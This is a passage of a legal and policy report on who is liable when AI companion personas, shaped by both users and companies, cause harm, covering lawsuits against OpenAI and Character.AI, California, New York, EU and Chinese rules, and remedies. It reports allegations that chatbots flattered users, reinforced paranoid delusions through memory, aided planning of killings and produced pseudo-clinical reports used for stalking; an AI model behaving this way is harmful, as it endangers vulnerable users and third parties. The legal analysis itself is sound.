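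User-made personas complicate Barrett's distinction. A user who writes a detailed character makes an expressive choice, which the model partly carries out. The free-speech argument may therefore be strongest for the personas that users shape most, although the company would be relying on the user's right rather than its own. The argument is weaker for a tendency to flatter that the user never asked for and the company says it never intended.

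No higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the parties settled in January 2026. No jury considered whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death, or how to divide the fault. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

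### Section 230 and the problem of two authors

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, even "in part". If a model wrote a harmful reply, the company that runs it probably isn't protected, however much the user contributed.

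The company's best defense is that it supplied a neutral tool. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a federal appeals court denied the site protection for questions that made users state discriminatory preferences, but protected it for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. A box for custom instructions is much like that comments box, but Roommates.com only displayed the comments, while a chatbot uses the instructions to generate new text.

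Section 230 could still protect Character.AI from claims over some parts of a persona. If Setzer wrote certain explicit replies himself, a claim based only on those words would be about information he provided. The protection could also cover a character description that one user wrote and another read, but it wouldn't extend to the replies the model generated from that description.

The *Garcia* ruling doesn't discuss Section 230. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that if the defendants weren't claiming to be publishers, their role under the First Amendment was unclear. The First Amendment and Section 230 defenses are hard to reconcile, because the more a company presents a persona's words as its own expression, the harder it is to say that someone else provided them. Lawyers can argue both in the alternative, but the conflict is hard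 to hide when the company and the user both wrote the persona.

In a defamation case in Georgia, OpenAI argued that the user is the author of what ChatGPT produces. It called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" for creating content that the user owns, and cited its terms of use. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that the court let the case proceed in January 2024. OpenAI won the following year on other grounds, including that its warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact.

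### The Soelberg cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the home they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months. Both estates are suing OpenAI, and no court has yet ruled on the chatbot's role in the deaths.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes both complaints. Over hundreds of hours, ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. It allegedly convinced him that his mother was also trying to kill him. ChatGPT's memory allegedly carried his delusions from one conversation into the next.

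| | Suit by Adams's estate | Suit by Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | First County Bank, her executor | Emily Lyons, his administrator |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Filed | Early December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |
| Death at issue | Hers | Mainly his |
| Soelberg's role | The killer | A victim |

Both estates bring claims for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and survival. Both also describe a persona that Soelberg and ChatGPT shaped together. The bank says ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built a universe out of it. Lyons says he was "more than ready to believe" the delusional world that ChatGPT created. Neither phrase weakens the claims much, since a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse, but OpenAI can quote both to argue that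 much of the fault was Soelberg's.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the one in state court. Federal judges can do this in exceptional circumstances under the *Colorado River* doctrine. OpenAI argued that the two cases only had to be substantially similar, and that the state case didn't have to resolve every issue, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026). Soelberg's estate answered that its case was distinct.

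Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He accepted that the cases overlapped but had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. He wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims might differ too, because a company can know about one risk and not the other. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law.

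The order is procedural, but the distinction could affect the result. OpenAI had long had rules about users who might harm themselves, so it is hard to call that risk unforeseeable. Adams's estate has to show that violence against someone else was also foreseeable, and it has to deal with her son's crime. But Adams took no part in his conversations, so OpenAI has much less basis for arguing that she was at fault. The two juries could also assign Soelberg different shares of the blame for two deaths that followed from the same chats.

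Soelberg's illness may reduce his legal liability less than his moral blame, because California's Civil Code makes people of unsound mind liable for the harm they do, though usually not for punitive damages. His state of mind could still help both estates show that the product was dangerous to people like him.

### Dividing $5 million

Under comparative fault, courts divide damages according to each party's share of the fault. Suppose a user kills his mother and then himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Each death causes $1 million in economic losses, such as lost income, and $4 million in other losses, such as the loss of companionship. In both cases, a California jury finds the user 60% at fault and the company 40%.

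| | User's death | Mother's death |
|---|---|---|
| Company's part of the $1m economic loss | $0.4m | $1m |
| Company's part of the $4m other loss | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Total from the company | $2m | $2.6m |

California reduces an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault, and it applies the same reduction when relatives sue over the person's death. The company therefore owes only 40% of the $5 million for the user's death. Strict liability doesn't change this, because California applies comparative fault to defective products too.

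The mother did nothing wrong, so her side's damages are not reduced. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, when several parties are at fault, each can be required to pay all of an innocent victim's economic losses but only its own percentage of the rest. The company pays the full $1 million in economic losses and 40% of the other $4 million. It can then try to recover $600,000 from the son's estate. The mother's side can also seek the remaining $2.4 million from the estate, which might include part of whatever the estate wins from the company.

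The company can use the son's 60% share even though he killed on purpose and the company was only careless. In 1991 a California appeals court upheld a similar division after an assault at a bar, with 75% of the fault assigned to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim.

If one company had trained the model and another had run the app, California courts would generally treat them as a unit for a strict liability claim, because both belong to the chain that supplied the defective product. Each could owe the family the full $2.6 million, although the family could collect it only once. The companies would then have to divide the cost between themselves, perhaps under an indemnity clause. This makes sense for the victim, who can't know which company's text or training mattered more.

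The result also depends heavily on the state. Since 2023, Florida has barred most people who are more than 50% at fault for their own injury from recovering damages, so a user's estate in the same position would get nothing there. In the real Soelberg cases, the deaths happened in Connecticut and the courts are in California, so the judges may first have to decide which state's rules on damages apply.

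No formula produces the 60/40 split. A jury would weigh what each party knew and did, and a replay test would be only part of the evidence. In Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the lawyer Yaghoubtil says that this kind of litigation "has not been tested" and that he is especially interested in how juries will divide fault between AI companies and their users.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

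Adams's case is one of twelve in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate them so that one judge could handle cases filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raine family and Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a new judge took over.

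The original request covered eight cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and users brought the other three themselves. The lawyers behind the request expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all eight. Their filing also treats memory as part of the design, alleging that ChatGPT fostered dependency through "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", along with sycophancy, human mannerisms and constant availability.

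A useful argument about authorship is that, although the intimate details came from the users, OpenAI decided to keep them and feed them back to the model. The argument is strongest for details the product saved without being asked, and weaker for a user who deliberately told it to remember a delusion. The jury would need each user's memory records to tell these cases apart.

The coordinated proceeding has grown since then. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts and added four more on October 14, 2026. The group expects the new cases to join the proceeding. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). As of early December, the proceeding appears to have produced no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a defective product.

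### Suits by states

On the same day in October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits share outside lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. A federal judge later sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore now consider many of the same claims.

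The eight newer suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they support this with alleged examples such as encouraging delusions or failing to discourage suicide. Some states add their own legal claims. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

A user's authorship should matter less here than in a suit over one death. States can usually seek penalties and court orders under consumer protection law without proving what caused a particular person's injury, so there may be no need to subtract a user's share of the fault. OpenAI could still argue that a persona in one of the examples was mostly the user's work. That would weaken the example, but it wouldn't rebut the claim that the company misled everyone else. Kentucky's case against Character.AI could raise the same issue.

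### The shooting suits

In the shooting cases, the user is plainly a wrongdoer, and the people suing never took part in the chats. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the Florida State University shooting in April 2025. Martin, in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that state authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. Joshi's lawsuit, filed in federal court in Florida in May 2026, accuses the gunman of battery and wrongful death and OpenAI of negligence, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. An OpenAI spokesman denied that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack.

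A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. Joshi has responded to the company's free-speech defense by arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's request by early December.

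The chat logs may determine whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. A few factual questions about a campus, spread over several weeks, would give a company little reason for suspicion. A long conversation in which the model kept helping despite evidence of the man's anger would be much worse for OpenAI. The persona matters more in that case because its replies might have strengthened his intention as well as given him information.

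If OpenAI is liable, Florida's rules could cost it more than California's. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a store's parking lot, Florida's Supreme Court held that careless companies couldn't reduce their share of the damages by blaming a gunman whose crime they should have foreseen. Lawmakers changed that rule for property owners in 2023. If the old rule still applies to chatbot companies, OpenAI might have to pay all of Joshi's damages, even if a jury thought the gunman was far more to blame.

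By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harms to consumers, including 30 new ones about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Another lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. If this is true, her delusions helped shape the plan, but they wouldn't excuse OpenAI for failing to block it.

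## What legislation settles in advance

Courts divide responsibility for a persona after someone has been hurt, and two juries can divide it differently. Legislators can give a company duties before anyone is hurt, and those duties can apply whatever the user typed. Most new chatbot laws put the duties on whoever offers the service to the public. Deciding which services these laws cover is harder, because a user can turn a general assistant into a companion with 26 words.

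### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines an operator as anyone who offers people in California a platform for talking to companion chatbots (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Character.AI easily fits that definition. Ayrin would not, because she didn't offer Leo to anyone else. A company that only rents its model to a companion app probably doesn't fit it either.

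Whether OpenAI is an operator depends on whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. The law covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), concludes that a system doesn't have to be designed for companionship to be covered, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. CalMatters (2025) also reported that the law would apply to companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is less certain, because coverage may depend on subjective judgments about what counts as a sustained relationship.

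The exemption for work tools seems to favor covering ChatGPT. It applies to a bot "used only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and people plainly use ChatGPT for more than that. Users like Ayrin therefore help bring an assistant within the law, but the duties still fall on the company.

Those duties are fairly modest. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Disclosure does little for users who wrote the persona themselves, since they are unlikely to be misled. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. This duty has no exception for personas that users designed or conversations they framed as fiction.

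Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The plaintiff must link the injury to a breach of one of the listed duties, but doesn't have to show that the chatbot was a defective product. Ayrin could not use SB 243 to recover the money she spent after Leo encouraged her to keep the $200 plan, because the law doesn't forbid giving an adult that kind of advice. The law leaves all other legal claims in place.

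### Adam's Law and memory

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) notes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1. SB 243's special protections for known minors appear to lapse in January, which could leave a six-month gap.

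Under Adam's Law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must turn off "persistent conversational memory" by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The default settings also block push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. A 16- or 17-year-old can return to a stored chat if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The company can give users of that age memory by default only if it has controls that stop its safeguards from weakening, such as limits on long conversations. This rule fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

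The definition of memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences", so custom instructions could remain active when memory is off. If a 16-year-old told ChatGPT to act as a possessive boyfriend, the instruction might carry over to every new chat.

However, the law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain behavior with children, no matter who asked for it. This includes simulating romantic interest, using excessive flattery, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern. It also includes soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", which is close to what Leo did when Ayrin worried about money. A child's instruction would not make the behavior acceptable, but it might help the operator show that its measures were reasonable,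 for example if the child had spent days getting around them.

An operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must pay for independent audits. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes how the chatbot works. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have qualified as one.

The law will also preserve some of the evidence an investigator needs. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, or if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, it must keep the relevant conversation records for at least three years. But the section mentions only conversations, so a company might keep the chat and lose the system prompt or memory that helped produce it. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a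 parent on the child's behalf, can sue, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

### No blaming the machine

Under another California law, AB 316, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

Defendants keep their other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. In the Soelberg cases, OpenAI couldn't escape liability by saying ChatGPT had acted on its own, but it could still argue that Soelberg was largely at fault.

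The word "used" means that the ban applies to users as well as companies. If Scott Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's user in California, the user couldn't argue in defense that the agent had decided to attack him. They could still argue that they had no reason to expect an attack. The two arguments rely on nearly the same facts, so AB 316 may change less than it appears to. But a defendant who argues foreseeability has to address what a careful person would have expected and checked, which is a much better question for a court than whether the agent had a will of its own.

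### New York and the other states

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines the systems it covers as those "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition narrower than California's because it depends on a system's design and specific features.

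| | California's SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | What the chatbot is capable of | What the chatbot is designed to do |
| Work tools it exempts | Those "used only" for listed purposes | Those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |
| A general assistant that a user has made into a companion | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | The state's attorney general |

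The difference matters most for personas that users shape. Suppose a man tells a general assistant to ask him every evening how he feels. In California, his instruction is merely evidence of what the product can do. In New York, the company could argue that he, not its designers, supplied the second of the three features, and that the questions weren't unprompted because he asked for them. This argument would be weaker if the company's own memory system had started the questions.

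New York gives operators of AI companions two main duties. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Counsel Stack's *§ 1702* (2026) requires them to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. Unlike California's notice, this one is required even if nobody would be misled. A person who runs a companion only for himself gets little protection from either duty, because the law defines a user as someone who isn't also the operator.

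Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and let individuals sue, with damages of $1,000 per violation in Oregon. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Companies have a lot at stake in how these bills define a chatbot. NPR's McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

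The United States has no federal equivalent. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the bill as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety.

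### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "deployer" differently from this report. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a bank does when it uses a chatbot to answer customers. A companion app company that rents its model is therefore usually the provider of the app, while the company that trained the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", with separate duties.

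People who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" have no duties as deployers, so Ayrin would have had none for Leo. The exclusion is less certain for an agent that publishes attacks on strangers, because what it does in public may no longer be purely personal. People who build a companion from scratch may still have duties as providers, because the definition of provider can include someone who puts a system into service for their own use, and the exclusion mentions only deployers. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue anyone over a private companion, but the wording does not rule it out.

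The provider's main duties toward companion users don't depend on who shaped the persona. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The ban on manipulation covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a company can't avoid it just by claiming good intentions. It would still be hard to apply to flattery that a user had requested, since "purposefully" suggests that somebody chose the technique.

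Someone who changes another company's system can take on the provider's duties, mainly when the system is "high-risk". This happens if they put their own name on such a system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a business that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become a provider. A romantic persona isn't normally high-risk, so someone who writes one doesn't become a provider this way.

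The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Custom instructions and memories involve no training, and even a serious hobbyist's fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, but the new Product Liability Directive does. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. A chatbot launched earlier may also come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the day of the change.

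Suppose a man in Germany starts using such a chatbot in 2027. He writes "always back me up" in his custom instructions. Over several months the product saves notes saying that his neighbors are watching him, and the persona increasingly agrees. He develops a psychotic illness and sues.

The directive lists software as a product, and its preamble includes software that runs in the cloud. This removes one of the main arguments in the American cases. The preamble also excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so the company might argue that his complaint is about words. He would answer, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, that the defect is in the software that produced them.

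A claimant can recover only for death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", or damage to property or data. A diagnosed psychosis would qualify, but feeling betrayed by an AI companion, or grieving for one that the company deleted, would not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. A court would probably care more about whether a chatbot's behavior changes as it gathers information about the user than about the technically correct argument, which the company could make, that the chatbot doesn't learn because memory doesn't change its weights. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain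 liable when that behavior causes harm.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. A company whose persona became dangerous only in its fourth month might want to use this defense. But the defense fails if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, which a company running a chatbot on its own servers can do at any time.

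The directive also helps when records are missing. Once the man presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its system prompt and dated records of what the system had stored in memory about him. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a good reason to keep those records.

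### Could a custom instruction count as a modification?

The company might argue that the man's instruction turned its safe product into a different one. Three of the laws define "substantial modification", but none of the definitions fits an ordinary custom instruction well.

| Law | What counts as a substantial modification | Ordinary custom instruction | Change that might count |
|---|---|---|---|
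| Adam's Law | A new version, release or update that materially changes the chatbot | No | A new memory system |
| AI Act | A change that the provider's assessment didn't plan for, and that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its purpose | Almost never | A hospital rebuilding a diagnostic tool |
| Product Liability Directive | Broadly, a change that the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and that alters the product and its risks | Very unlikely | Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals |

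A company that invites custom instructions can hardly claim that it didn't foresee them, and that claim is only somewhat more plausible when a user writes text to defeat its safeguards.

Even a user who substantially modified a product would not usually become its manufacturer, because the directive requires that he modify it outside the original maker's control and then supply it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who retrains a downloaded model and sells access to it as a companion would meet both conditions. If he retrained it only for his own use and it harmed his neighbor, he would not count as its manufacturer, and she would have to rely on national negligence law.

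What the user typed matters more when a court sets damages, because the court can reduce or refuse them if the injured person was also at fault. In the German example, "always back me up" is weak evidence of fault because it is an ordinary request. It would be stronger evidence if the user had ignored several clear warnings while he was well.

Under the directive, a company's liability to other victims doesn't fall because somebody else also contributed to the harm. In the earlier example of a user who killed his mother and then himself, a California company that was 40% at fault owed $2.6 million of the $5 million for the mother's death. Under the directive, if the company's product was defective and helped to cause her death, it would owe the full $5 million, to the extent that national law compensates the non-economic losses. It could then try to recover some of that from the son's estate.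 The son's fault could still reduce the award for his own death.

Companies cannot contract out of this liability, so a $100 cap like those in the American terms of service would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

### China's rules on companions

China had used its criminal law against the makers of Alien Chat. Its new regulation on humanlike AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, is broader and applies before anyone has committed a crime. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that it bans platforms from generating content that could lead users into questionable decisions by manipulating their feelings, or that might trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. Platforms must also warn users about relying on them too much, and they can't make replacing social interaction an objective of their services.

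The rules bind the companies that provide these services. The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to services offered to the public that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. That wording covers the platform on which a person writes a companion for his own use, but not the person himself.

Users can still bear much of the burden. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down companion services. Li Linlin, 24, told Fu that she never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Some users tried to revive their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. This may partly work, since much of a persona is stored as text, but it moves people to services that may have weaker safeguards.

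The regulation as Fu describes it doesn't require companies to delete every companion, and ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps for personalized characters. So it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the rules and how much from companies deciding that compliance wasn't worth the expense.

### A general duty of care

Detailed lists go out of date, so some campaigners want a broader statutory duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and courts and regulators would decide what is reasonable as the technology changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes such a duty for developers and deployers, to protect minors, and would require them to run safety tests and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that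 no federal law specifically requires them to test chatbots for harm to children.

In its analysis of AB 316, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's existing duty of care, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. But courts usually apply this rule only after somebody has been hurt, and by then the company may be unable to pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under license. This risk of insolvency is a strong reason to prevent harm rather than rely on damages afterward.

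There are also serious arguments against broad rules. Writing for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks inconvenience adults and force chatbots to collect more personal information. She would have parents switch on a device setting once to signal to apps that the user is a child. She also opposes mandatory time limits, thinks it is wrong to make sycophancy a scapegoat, and warns that differing state laws would be complicated to follow.

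Her privacy objection is strong. Under Adam's Law, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so an adult who wants a romantic companion with a long memory may have to prove his age to a company that already knows much about him. But a signal that parents have to switch on would miss the children whose parents don't, and companies could again say they didn't know those users were minors. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a similar dispute over state bills that apply only when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor.

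Her dismissal of sycophancy is less convincing. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update shows that a company can make its chatbot much more sycophantic by accident, and studies have found large differences between models. A law dictating exactly how agreeable a chatbot may be would be a mistake, but requiring companies to test for sycophancy before release seems reasonable.

Compliance costs are harder for small operators to bear. OpenAI can afford audits and risk assessments, but someone running a companion site alone may shut it down or ignore the law. With damages of $1,000 per violation, a company would owe at least $10 million if 10,000 users each proved an injury from one missing safeguard. The need to prove injury makes a total like that unlikely, but a small company's insurer would still worry about it.

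Adults have an interest in shaping their own companions, and most new American rules respect that interest by focusing on children. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* would go further, treating chatbots as products and protecting users of every age. This is fairer to someone like Soelberg, who was an adult and, according to his estate, badly needed protection. It also creates a risk that companies will make every companion bland to avoid lawsuits.

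Memory is a good place to look for a compromise, because a company can handle it more carefully without deciding what kind of companion an adult may have. Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* suggests asking for consent to personalization, limiting how long a company keeps sensitive data, and testing whether deletion removes a memory or only suppresses it temporarily. Under such a duty, Ayrin could still have asked for a possessive boyfriend, but OpenAI would have had to test what happens when many people make that request and talk to the resulting persona for months.

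## Acting on a persona known to be harmful

Testing before release will miss some harmful personas, so someone has to act when one is discovered. Users can often fix a persona that harms only themselves, if they notice the problem. If the persona harms someone else, or has convinced its user that nothing is wrong, the deployer usually has to act.

### What each remedy does

| Remedy | Who can do it | Evidence it can destroy | Whom it can hurt |
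|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a memory | The user or the deployer | The wording the model had read | Almost nobody |
| Clear all memory | The user or the deployer | Everything the product had inferred about the user | A user who relied on being remembered |
| Remove custom instructions | The user; the deployer can stop applying them | Proof of what the user asked for | A user who liked the persona's manner |
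| Move the user to another model | The deployer, and sometimes the user | Little, if the old model still exists | A user attached to the old model's style |
| Suspend the account | The deployer | The user's own access to his records | The user, who may lose unrelated work |
| Change or retire the model for everyone | The developer | The chance to replay a message on the same weights | Everyone with a harmless persona |

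The first three remedies change only the text the model reads, so a replay test can help choose between them. In the earlier invented example of a man who had stopped taking his medicine, removing either the memory or his instruction would prevent most of the harmful replies, and removing both would prevent nearly all of them. He should also start a new chat, because the model would otherwise keep reading the persona's old replies. A corrected memory may not stay corrected if the product can infer the same false thing again from old chats.

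Moving the user to another model changes the weights but keeps the memory and instructions that shaped the persona. A companion app that uses another company's model can do this without retraining. Suspending the account stops the persona there at once, but it can't retract anything the user has already sent to other people, and the user may open a new account. Whichever remedy a deployer chooses, it should copy the full record first.

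### Doe v. OpenAI

In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on April 9, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her and that OpenAI left his account open after she reported him. Doe had no access to his chat logs when she sued, so she relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

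After months of heavy GPT-4o use, the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot allegedly told him he was "being watched and warned" and treated helicopters near his home as surveillance. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

His email is also the best evidence of how he shaped the persona. He wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", and that this changed through "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". If he is right, the model's answers once contradicted him, and his persistence changed them. But OpenAI also changed GPT-4o that year, and Doe's lawyers argue that the memory feature helped the chatbot mirror his beliefs.

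After Doe ended the relationship, ChatGPT allegedly generated dozens of reports about her that looked like clinical assessments. One gave her former partner a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. By this account, the model supplied much of the scoring and the professional tone for accusations that came from him.

| Date | What happened, according to Doe |
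|---|---|
| August 28, 2025 | OpenAI deactivates his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day |
| August 29 | OpenAI restores the account and apologizes |
| By August 31 | He sends OpenAI a link to a report that gives Doe's full name; staff treat his emails as an account-access problem |
| November 13 | Doe emails OpenAI, names him as her stalker, describes the reports and asks for a permanent ban |
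| November 14 | OpenAI's support team calls her report "extremely serious and troubling"; she hears nothing more |
| December 31 | He threatens her by voicemail, then has ChatGPT encode a message implying that she may be dead, which he sends to her and her family |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon |
| April 8 | A court that had found him incompetent to stand trial orders his release, because the state took too long to move him to a mental health facility |

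The complaint treats the August decision to restore the man's account as reckless, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what set off the flag. The complaint says the account the reviewer restored contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion", but Doe knows of that title from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, which doesn't prove that the chat existed in August. Another chat was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that this refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. A reviewer could reasonably have decided that the man wasn't planning to use a weapon. But he could still have been stalking someone, and the complaint says his chats named the people he was targeting.

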